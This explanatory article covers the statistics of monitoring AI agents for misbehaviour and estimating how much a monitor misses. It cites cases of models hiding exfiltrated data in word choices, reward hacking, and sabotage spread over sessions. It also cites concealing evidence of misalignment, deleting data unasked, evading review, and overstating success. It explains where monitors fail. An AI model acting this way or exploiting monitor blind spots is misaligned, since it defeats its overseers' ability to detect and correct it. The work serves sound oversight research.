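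By Wald's approximation, the test needs an average of about eight sessions for a bad system and between four and five for an innocent one. The true averages are a session or two higher because the total usually overshoots the bound. A test with a fixed number of sessions needs about 13 for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

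An operator will normally keep monitoring a system after clearing it, so one option is to drop the lower bound and condemn the system only if the combined likelihood ratio reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability that an innocent system ever reaches that level is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts.

Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every session makes false alarms much more likely. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies how to detect changes in systems graded by language models, re-ran a standard test at the 5% level after each observation. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A sequential test designed to stay valid under constant checking raised false alarms on about 3% of unchanged streams and detected 83% to 100% of the real changes.

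A test without a lower bound is slow to detect a system that starts misbehaving late. With a d′ of 1, the total falls by 0.5 per innocent session on average, so after 200 of them it stands near −100. If an update then makes the system misbehave, the total takes about 200 more sessions to return to zero. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. Ville's guarantee then no longer holds, because every reset gives an innocent system another chance to reach the upper bound.

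### Adding scores or waiting for one alarm

A simpler policy is to condemn a system after its first alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per session, this condemns 63% of innocent systems within 1,000 sessions. To lower that 63% to 1%, the operator must cut the false-alarm rate to 0.001% per session, at which the example monitor catches only 26% of bad sessions.

Whether adding the scores does better depends on how many sessions the misbehaviour affects. If a bad system shifts the score by 1 in each of 16 sessions, the sum has a d′ of 4 by the square-root rule. If it shifts the score in only one of them, the sum moves a sixteenth as far and its d′ is 0.25. The table compares the two rules when the operator allows 1% of innocent systems to be condemned over the 16 sessions:

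| What the bad system does | Detection by adding scores | Detection by any alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts all 16 sessions, d′ = 1 each | 95% | 19% |
| Shifts one session, d′ = 1 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Shifts one session, d′ = 3.61 | 8% | 65% |

Adding suits a faint, constant habit, and waiting for an alarm suits a rare, conspicuous act. Neither can find a rare, faint one.

The likelihood ratio gives a rule for cases in between. If a bad system misbehaves in a share p of its sessions, the likelihood ratio of one session's score is:

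(1 − p) + p × likelihood ratio of the score in a bad session

Suppose p is 5% and the operator uses the example monitor. An ordinary session multiplies the evidence by at least 0.95, so innocent sessions can only slowly cancel the evidence from a bad one. A score of 2.2, just too low for an alarm, multiplies it by 1.16. A score of 4 multiplies it by about 140, which is enough on its own to conclude that the system misbehaves under the bounds above. Nobody knows p in advance, but an operator can run the test for several values of p and average the resulting likelihood ratios.

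Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) compared the two approaches on a related problem in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Someone who has tampered with a server could hide stolen data in a model's word choices. To check for this, the owner repeats each request on a trusted server and looks for tokens that differ. Tiny numerical differences between machines also change tokens, so 41% to 87% of responses with no hidden data contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model.

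The pooled test checks each response, at seven cut-offs, for a mismatch too large for numerical noise to explain easily. It multiplies the evidence across responses at each cut-off, then averages the seven results. It is set to allow false alarms on at most 1% of untampered streams. In the easier of two settings, it detected all 1,000 tampered streams for each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, and flagged no untampered streams. A rule triggered by the first "dangerous" token flagged 98% to 100% of untampered streams of 250 responses, and detected no tampered streams in the easier setting.

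Pooling doesn't fully explain the pooled test's advantage over the single-token rule, because that rule checked for a kind of mismatch that the tampering in the easier setting didn't produce. The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would provide, because the streams were randomly resampled from a much smaller set of responses. In the harder setting, where the tampering imitated numerical noise, the pooled test caught every stream in three of the twelve conditions and no streams in six others.

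### Harmless quirks accumulate too

All these calculations treat a system's sessions as independent, but the same model produces them all. Suppose an innocent model habitually deletes temporary files, and this raises its false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.9%. After 1,450 sessions it will have set off about 27 alarms, as many as the model that sabotages 1% of its sessions. Pooling more sessions would strengthen the mistaken case against the innocent model.

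A person can tell a saboteur from a model that only tidies up by reading the 27 flagged sessions, which takes about four and a half hours. About 13 of the sessions will contain sabotage if the model is a saboteur, and none will if it only tidies up.

An operator who relies on scores alone can treat each model's sessions as a cluster. Suppose a model's quirks give the scores from any two of its sessions a correlation of 0.1, whether the model is innocent or bad. By the formula for correlated sources, 16 sessions then provide as much evidence as 6.4 independent ones, and no number of sessions provides more than 10 independent ones would. If each session has a d′ of 1, the sum of 16 scores has a d′ of 2.5, instead of the 4 it would have if the sessions were independent. Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate therefore falls from 95% to 58%, and it can't exceed 80% even with unlimited sessions.

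Ignoring the correlation between sessions is worse, because an operator who sets the threshold for 1% false alarms as if sessions were independent will wrongly flag 7% of innocent models after 16 sessions and 41% after 1,000.

Social scientists have long made this correction for people surveyed in groups, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies it to tests of language models, which often ask several questions about one passage. The usual standard error of an average score assumes independent questions. The clustered version adds a term for pairs of questions in the same cluster:

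clustered error² = usual error² + (1/n²) × sum of (score i − average) × (score j − average)

Here n is the number of questions, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions that share a cluster. The products cancel out on average if scores within clusters are unrelated, and each cluster counts as a single observation if they are identical. On three benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the usual standard errors. At a ratio of 3.05, nine questions carry about as much information as one independent question.

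The correction needs many clusters, and all of one model's sessions form a single cluster. To learn how much harmless quirks vary, the operator has to score a range of innocent models. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit matters. A detector raised no false alarms in 960 samples of user traffic, which would put its false-alarm rate below about 0.3% if the samples were independent. But the samples came from only 24 weeks, and users in the same week share topics and habits. Treating each week as one observation raises the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to about 12%.

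Sequential tests can work despite some kinds of dependence. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop an agent early when it is heading for a wrong answer, using scores for each step. Because those scores depend on one another, it sets the threshold from the highest value the evidence reached in each successful run. An operator could do the same for whole systems, with one maximum per innocent model. But certifying a 5% false-alarm rate would then take 59 innocent models, and few operators have that many.

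*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that a sequential likelihood-ratio test can control false alarms without independence, as long as the chance of a suspicious event stays below an assumed level at every task, whatever happened before. The tidy model breaks that condition if the assumed level is 1%. Raising the level to 2% would protect the tidy model, but the test could then no longer detect the saboteur, whose sessions raise alarms 1.9% of the time.

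Comparing a model with its own earlier behaviour can keep a constant quirk from counting as evidence of misbehaviour. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that sends each prompt to both a baseline model and the model under test, scores the two answers, and adds up evidence that the scores differ by more than a chosen tolerance. Because the test only detects changes since the baseline, it misses any misbehaviour that both models share.

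### Finding violations across many agents' records

The operator doesn't have to decide in advance which sessions belong together. Xu reports that Stein and colleagues argue in *Detecting safety violations across many agent traces* (2026) that judges who read one trace (the record of one agent's run) at a time are bound to miss failures that are visible only across traces. They pooled evidence over sets of 10 to 600 traces to look for abuse spread over several runs, and for reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of its success.

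A later study involving three of the same researchers, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), measures the gain from pooling evidence. It deals with people who split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and give them to agents under different accounts. Although this is misuse by people, a model that spread sabotage over many sessions would pose much the same problem.

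An ordinary text monitor first scores each request from 0 to 1. The system then clusters the request with similar ones from other accounts and keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster. When the sum of the highest few scores passes a threshold, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether they form an attack. The system also drops duplicates from each cluster, so repeating one odd but innocent request doesn't raise the sum.

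Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks in ordinary traffic and counted an attack as caught if the system refused any part of it. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent conversations with a refusal:

| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across conversations | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
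| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across conversations | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The gain from pooling is modest. At the higher volume, the pooled monitor catches five or six more of the 50 attacks, and it would still refuse about 400 of 27,200 innocent conversations. Pooling helped more when the operator wanted to catch a larger share of attacks. To catch 85% of them at that volume, the ordinary monitor had to refuse 9.0% of innocent conversations, compared with 4.3% for the pooled monitor. Brown and colleagues found that this advantage narrowed as innocent traffic grew, and real traffic could easily contain far more than 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one.

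Khilar explains why more traffic makes coordinated misuse harder to detect. Innocent users also act alike, because students share homework and companies send templated prompts from several accounts. A group of bad accounts stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive innocent group that week. Khilar tested methods for detecting customers who use 50 accounts to copy a model's abilities. In the final test, on 17 held-out weeks of chat traffic, the best-calibrated methods caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that examined accounts one by one caught almost no campaigns.

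In those tests, however, the bad accounts made up 14% to 50% of each sample. When they made up 2.5% or less, no method achieved useful detection at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Innocent customers who ran a standard maths test from three or ten accounts also set off one detector in about 80% of weeks.

*Hodoscope* (2026) compares sets of agent runs, for example from different models, and shows a reviewer which groups of similar behaviour are more common in one set than another. This works less well if misbehaviour is equally common in every set, and misbehaviour that occurs in only one or two runs may not form a visible group. The reviewer still has to decide whether the behaviour in an unusual group is bad.

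That decision can be hard to automate, as two cases from agents in everyday use suggest. *Taxi* (2026) describes grouping similar steps from many runs. One group contained steps that went beyond what the task allowed, which nobody had noticed in the separate runs. Another contained near-identical login failures at the same outside service, all caused by a single revoked credential. A monitor that counted every failed login as separate evidence of a break-in would have wrongly flagged the agent.

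## Estimating how often misbehaviour occurs and how much is missed

Precision depends on the base rate, and every base rate used so far was an assumption. An operator can't look up the real rate, because people usually review only the sessions that a monitor flags. They can count the bad sessions among the flagged ones, but not the bad sessions that the monitor missed.

### Correcting the flag rate

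The operator does know what share of sessions the monitor flags. That share mixes correct alarms with false ones:

flag rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from both sides leaves base rate × (detection rate − false-alarm rate) on the right, so:

base rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. Researchers now apply it to language models that grade other models' work, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

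Suppose a monitor flags 1.1% of sessions and detects 90% of bad ones. If its false-alarm rate is exactly 1%, the base rate is 0.11%. But if the operator knows only that the false-alarm rate is between 0.9% and 1.1%, the estimate ranges from zero to about 0.22%, or from zero to about 2,200 bad sessions in a million. An error in the detection rate matters much less. If the monitor detects 80% of bad sessions instead of 90%, the estimate rises only from 0.11% to 0.13%.

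Estimating a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 sessions known to be innocent. Even that precision isn't enough if misbehaviour is very rare, because at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, bad sessions raise the flag rate only from 1% to 1.009%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing which cases to label to make the final estimate as precise as possible, which here would mean labelling mostly innocent sessions.

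Calibration sets are often far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. If the model matched fewer than 3.2% of the pairs in the full data, the formula would give a negative rate, which the study replaces with zero. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.7% to 9%, so the true rate, and therefore the cut-off, could be well above or below 3.2%. The study allows for this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the papers and the calibration results.

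The correction also assumes that the monitor makes errors at the same rates on live traffic as on the calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one calibration for several models requires the judge's error rates to be the same for all of them. An operator who replaces the agent with a newer model may therefore need to recalibrate the monitor.

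The formula has nothing to correct when a monitor flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language-model judge of agents that handle transactions recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative. That is right if the detection rate is unknown, but an operator who knows it can use the absence of flags to put an upper limit on the base rate. No flags in 3,000 sessions would put the base rate below about 0.5% for a monitor that detects 20% of bad sessions, and below about 0.11% for one that detects 90%.

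Reviewing the alarms removes the need for a precise false-alarm rate. In the earlier example of a million sessions, reviewers confirm 90 of the 10,089 alarms. Dividing 90 by the 90% detection rate gives 100 bad sessions. But if the monitor detects only 9% of bad sessions, the same 90 confirmed cases would mean there were 1,000. Rereading the alarms would not reveal the difference, but a second source of evidence might.

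### Capture–recapture

Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the next catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. An operator can do the same with two sources that find bad sessions separately. Suppose a monitor and users' complaints produce these confirmed cases in a month:

| | Users complained | Users didn't complain |
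|---|---|---|
| Monitor flagged the session | 40 | 40 |
| Monitor stayed quiet | 10 | unknown |

The monitor flagged 40 of the 50 sessions that users complained about, so its detection rate seems to be about 80%. It found 80 cases in all, and 80/0.8 is 100. The two sources together found 90, which leaves about 10 that both missed. In general:

total cases = (cases found by A × cases found by B)/(cases found by both)

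With only 50 complaints, the monitor's detection rate could be anywhere from 66% to 90%, and the total anywhere from 90 to about 120.

A larger error arises if the sources aren't independent among bad sessions. If there were another 400 bad sessions too subtle for the monitor or any user to notice, the table and the estimate of 100 would stay the same, but the true total would be 500 and the monitor would detect 16% of them.

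The estimate is still poor even if the two sources catch a few of the subtle sessions. Suppose the monitor catches 10% of them and users report 2%. The monitor then finds 120 cases in total, users find 58, and about 41 appear in both lists. The formula gives about 171, roughly a third of the true total. Applying it separately to conspicuous and subtle cases would fix this in theory, but on average less than one subtle case would appear in both lists, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

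Dependence can also make the estimate too high. This happens if users mostly complain about rude or false replies while the monitor mostly catches misuse of credentials, because few cases will then appear in both lists. A third source would let the operator check whether some pairs of sources overlap more than others, but it wouldn't reveal a kind of misbehaviour that all three miss.

### Error rates without known answers

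Capture–recapture requires someone to confirm which cases are real misbehaviour. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two medical tests without knowing who was ill, by giving both tests to two populations with different rates of disease.

Here is an invented example with two monitors. Each reads 100,000 sessions from agents with access to live systems and 100,000 from agents confined to a sandbox, and nobody labels any of the sessions:

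| Result | Live access | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag the session | 1,309 | 113 |
| Only monitor A flags it | 1,471 | 976 |
| Only monitor B flags it | 4,991 | 4,952 |
| Neither flags it | 92,229 | 93,959 |

If the monitors' alarms in the live-access group were unrelated, they would coincide about 175 times, not 1,309. Under conditional independence, only a mixture of bad and innocent sessions can produce that excess. Each cell gives an equation. The one for double alarms is:

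share flagged by both = base rate × detection rate A × detection rate B + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate A × false-alarm rate B

Each column gives three independent numbers, because its four counts must add up to 100,000. The two columns together give six numbers, enough to solve for the six unknowns, which are a base rate for each group and a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each monitor. The solution is base rates of 2% and 0.1%, detection rates of 90% and 70%, and false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. A mirror-image solution swaps bad and innocent, but the operator can reject it if each monitor is better than chance. One group alone would give only three numbers, too few for its five unknowns. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* notes that three independent tests on one population also work, with seven numbers for seven unknowns.

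According to *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, the method assumes that the populations have different base rates, that each test has the same error rates in both populations, and that the tests are conditionally independent.

Monitors of AI agents could easily break the last two. Agents in a sandbox do different innocent work from agents on live systems, so their false-alarm rates may differ. Suppose also that none of the 200,000 sessions contains misbehaviour, but 2% of the live-access sessions and 0.1% of the sandbox ones are authorised security tests, which monitor A flags 90% of the time and monitor B 70%. The table would look the same, and the method would report the security tests as misbehaviour. The equations only show that some group of sessions tends to set off both monitors, so someone still has to read a sample to find out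 what the group is.

The method also needs a lot of data when false alarms are rare. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* considers using about 80,000 samples in a planned trial of a tuberculosis test for vaccinated cattle. Assuming the test has the same error rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated animals would halve that number. But if the assumption were false, the results would be biased in opposite directions in the two groups.

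### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI has released figures from a monitor of its staff's coding agents (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the full record of each session, including the agent's written reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session ending. Over five months it read tens of millions of trajectories (records of agents' runs). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which covers conduct such as coherent scheming.

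A thousand alerts in, say, 20 million trajectories is a flag rate of 1 in 20,000. The base rate of misbehaviour could be higher or lower, because the alerts include deliberate tests and any false alarms but leave out an unknown number of missed cases. Less than 0.1% of traffic was not monitored at all, which could still be up to 20,000 trajectories, or 20 times the number of alerts. This traffic came mainly from bespoke or local setups, which may not resemble the rest.

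OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others. Because both sources found every case that employees reported, the capture–recapture formula gives an estimate of zero misses. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of reports. With ten reports, the monitor's true detection rate on such cases could still be as low as 74%, and with 50 it could be as low as 94%.

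Even thousands of reports wouldn't show that the monitor misses little, because employees report what they notice. An agent that deletes someone's files is likely to prompt a report, and the deletion is also easy for the monitor to find in the record. Suppose 200 of 1,000 bad sessions are conspicuous. The monitor catches all 200, and employees report 20 of them. Of the 800 subtle sessions, the monitor catches 160 and employees report none. The monitor has then caught every session that employees reported and 340 others, but it has missed 640.

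The overlap is still some evidence in the monitor's favour, since a reported case that it had missed would have exposed a fault. But according to Tarre, OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic.

Deliberate concealment would make the two sources even less independent. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since those models could have learned to evade detection.

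### Random audits

The most direct way to count misses is to have people read a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm, but the sample must be very large when misses are rare. In the example of a million sessions, 10 of the 989,911 unflagged ones are bad. A person who reads 3,000 unflagged sessions, at ten minutes each, spends 500 hours and will almost certainly find nothing. That result is compatible with as many as 990 misses, so the monitor's detection rate could be as low as 8%.

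An operator can learn more from the same hours of review by reading more of the sessions that scored just below the threshold. In the normal model, nine of the ten missed sessions are among the 90,000 or so that scored highest below the threshold. Reviewers still need to read some low-scoring sessions, because a monitor that can't recognise a kind of misbehaviour may score it the same as ordinary behaviour.

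The operator must then divide the number of discoveries in each sample by the share of sessions sampled. These shares can vary widely. One monitor of Anthropic's internal traffic reads 25% of the most consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other traffic involving tools, according to rud.is (2026), a blog that discusses the company's August 2026 risk report. One bad case found in the 25% sample counts as four, while one found in the 0.2% sample counts as 500 and could greatly change the estimated total.

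A second stage then filters out false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories a week to human reviewers. The reviewers learn little about what the monitor missed, because they see only suspicious trajectories. If they also read 50 randomly chosen unflagged trajectories a week for a year and found nothing bad, they could conclude that fewer than about 0.12% of unflagged trajectories were bad.

Reviewers who wrongly judge 1% of innocent sessions guilty would make 30 false discoveries in a sample of 3,000. Scaled up to the whole traffic, that would give an estimate of about 9,900 misses when there are really ten. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* notes that ignoring errors in the reference standard can make a disease look rarer or more common than it is. Rereading every session judged guilty would remove many of the false discoveries, but it wouldn't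 help with misbehaviour that leaves no sign in the record, which reviewers miss for the same reason the monitor does.

### Planted cases

An operator can also plant sessions that contain known misbehaviour and count how many the monitor flags, which takes much less work. If the monitor catches 270 of 300 planted cases, its detection rate on such cases is between about 87% and 93%. But the planted cases may not resemble the real ones.

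OpenAI used several test sets for the monitor described in its system card for GPT-5.5 (a system card is a safety report that accompanies a new model). The results differ widely:

| Test set | Share the monitor caught |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own sabotage test | 100% |
| BashArena | 99.1% |
| 21 real transcripts labelled severity 3 | 97.6% |
| 63 transcripts labelled as borderline severity 3 | 69% |
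| Severity 3 traffic, with its category removed from the monitor's instructions | Less than half |

Severity runs from 0 to 4, and in the last three rows a case counts as caught only if the monitor rated it 3 or higher. The last row simulates a new kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described to the monitor. The monitor still rated 95% of this traffic at severity 2 or higher, but OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4. The company was developing further stages to bring unusual low-severity cases to the reviewers' attention.

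The 97.6% comes from classifying each of the 21 transcripts ten times, which shows how consistent the monitor is but adds no new cases. Even a perfect score on 21 cases would be compatible with a true detection rate of 87%. If OpenAI found those transcripts through earlier alerts, they would leave out the kinds of misbehaviour its monitors tend to miss.

Planted cases can also look artificial. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 whether records came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of records from conventional tests, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A monitor built on a similar model might pick up the same cues and flag planted cases more readily than real ones, which would make the estimated detection rate too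 high. The estimate could also be too low if the writers of the planted cases hide the misbehaviour more skilfully than real agents do.

### Published rates

OpenAI's system cards for 2026 include estimates of how often its models misbehave in realistic use. Williams and colleagues describe the method, which is to take real conversations with an older model, replace the last reply with one from the new model, and have a language model grade it. With a similar approach, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. The method can't support four decimal places of precision, because a grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.047% would give the same figure even if there were no violations.

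The GPT-5.5 card reports that the monitor rated 0.01% of the model's final turns in simulated internal coding work as severity 3. It also gives a detection rate of 97.6%, so if there were no false alarms, the corrected rate is still about 0.01%. If the monitor caught only 45% of misbehaviour, as it might with unfamiliar kinds, the corrected rate would be 0.022%. If its false-alarm rate were 0.01%, the corrected rate would be zero. Ruling out a false-alarm rate that high would take about 30,000 innocent cases without a false alarm.

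Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a severity 3 rate of 0.251% for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 1 in 400 tasks, based on the chart in the model's card. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The rate is 25 times the figure in the GPT-5.5 card, but OpenAI warns that severity levels aren't directly comparable between cards. When OpenAI measured both models the same way, Sol still took severity 3 actions more often.

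When one monitor checks two models, their rates of misbehaviour can be compared without knowing the monitor's detection rate, as long as it is the same for both. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor raised few false alarms and caught the same share of each model's misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved about half as often as Sol. If it raised few false alarms but was half as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour, the two models misbehaved about equally often.

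OpenAI can check its forecasts against real traffic after a model's release. Across 60 comparisons, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and found 35.2. Because the same graders produced both the forecasts and the actual rates, the agreement shows that the simulation resembles real use but doesn't measure how much misbehaviour the graders miss in both. Rare failures are also likely to be missing from the sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

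Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public dataset, it found severe cases of agents evading review and of agents overstating success, in about 2% of sessions each. It found almost none of either in Transluce's own sessions. One user accounted for nearly half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. Transluce designed the judge mainly to avoid false alarms in severe cases and found that lies by omission were hard to catch, so the true rates may well be higher.
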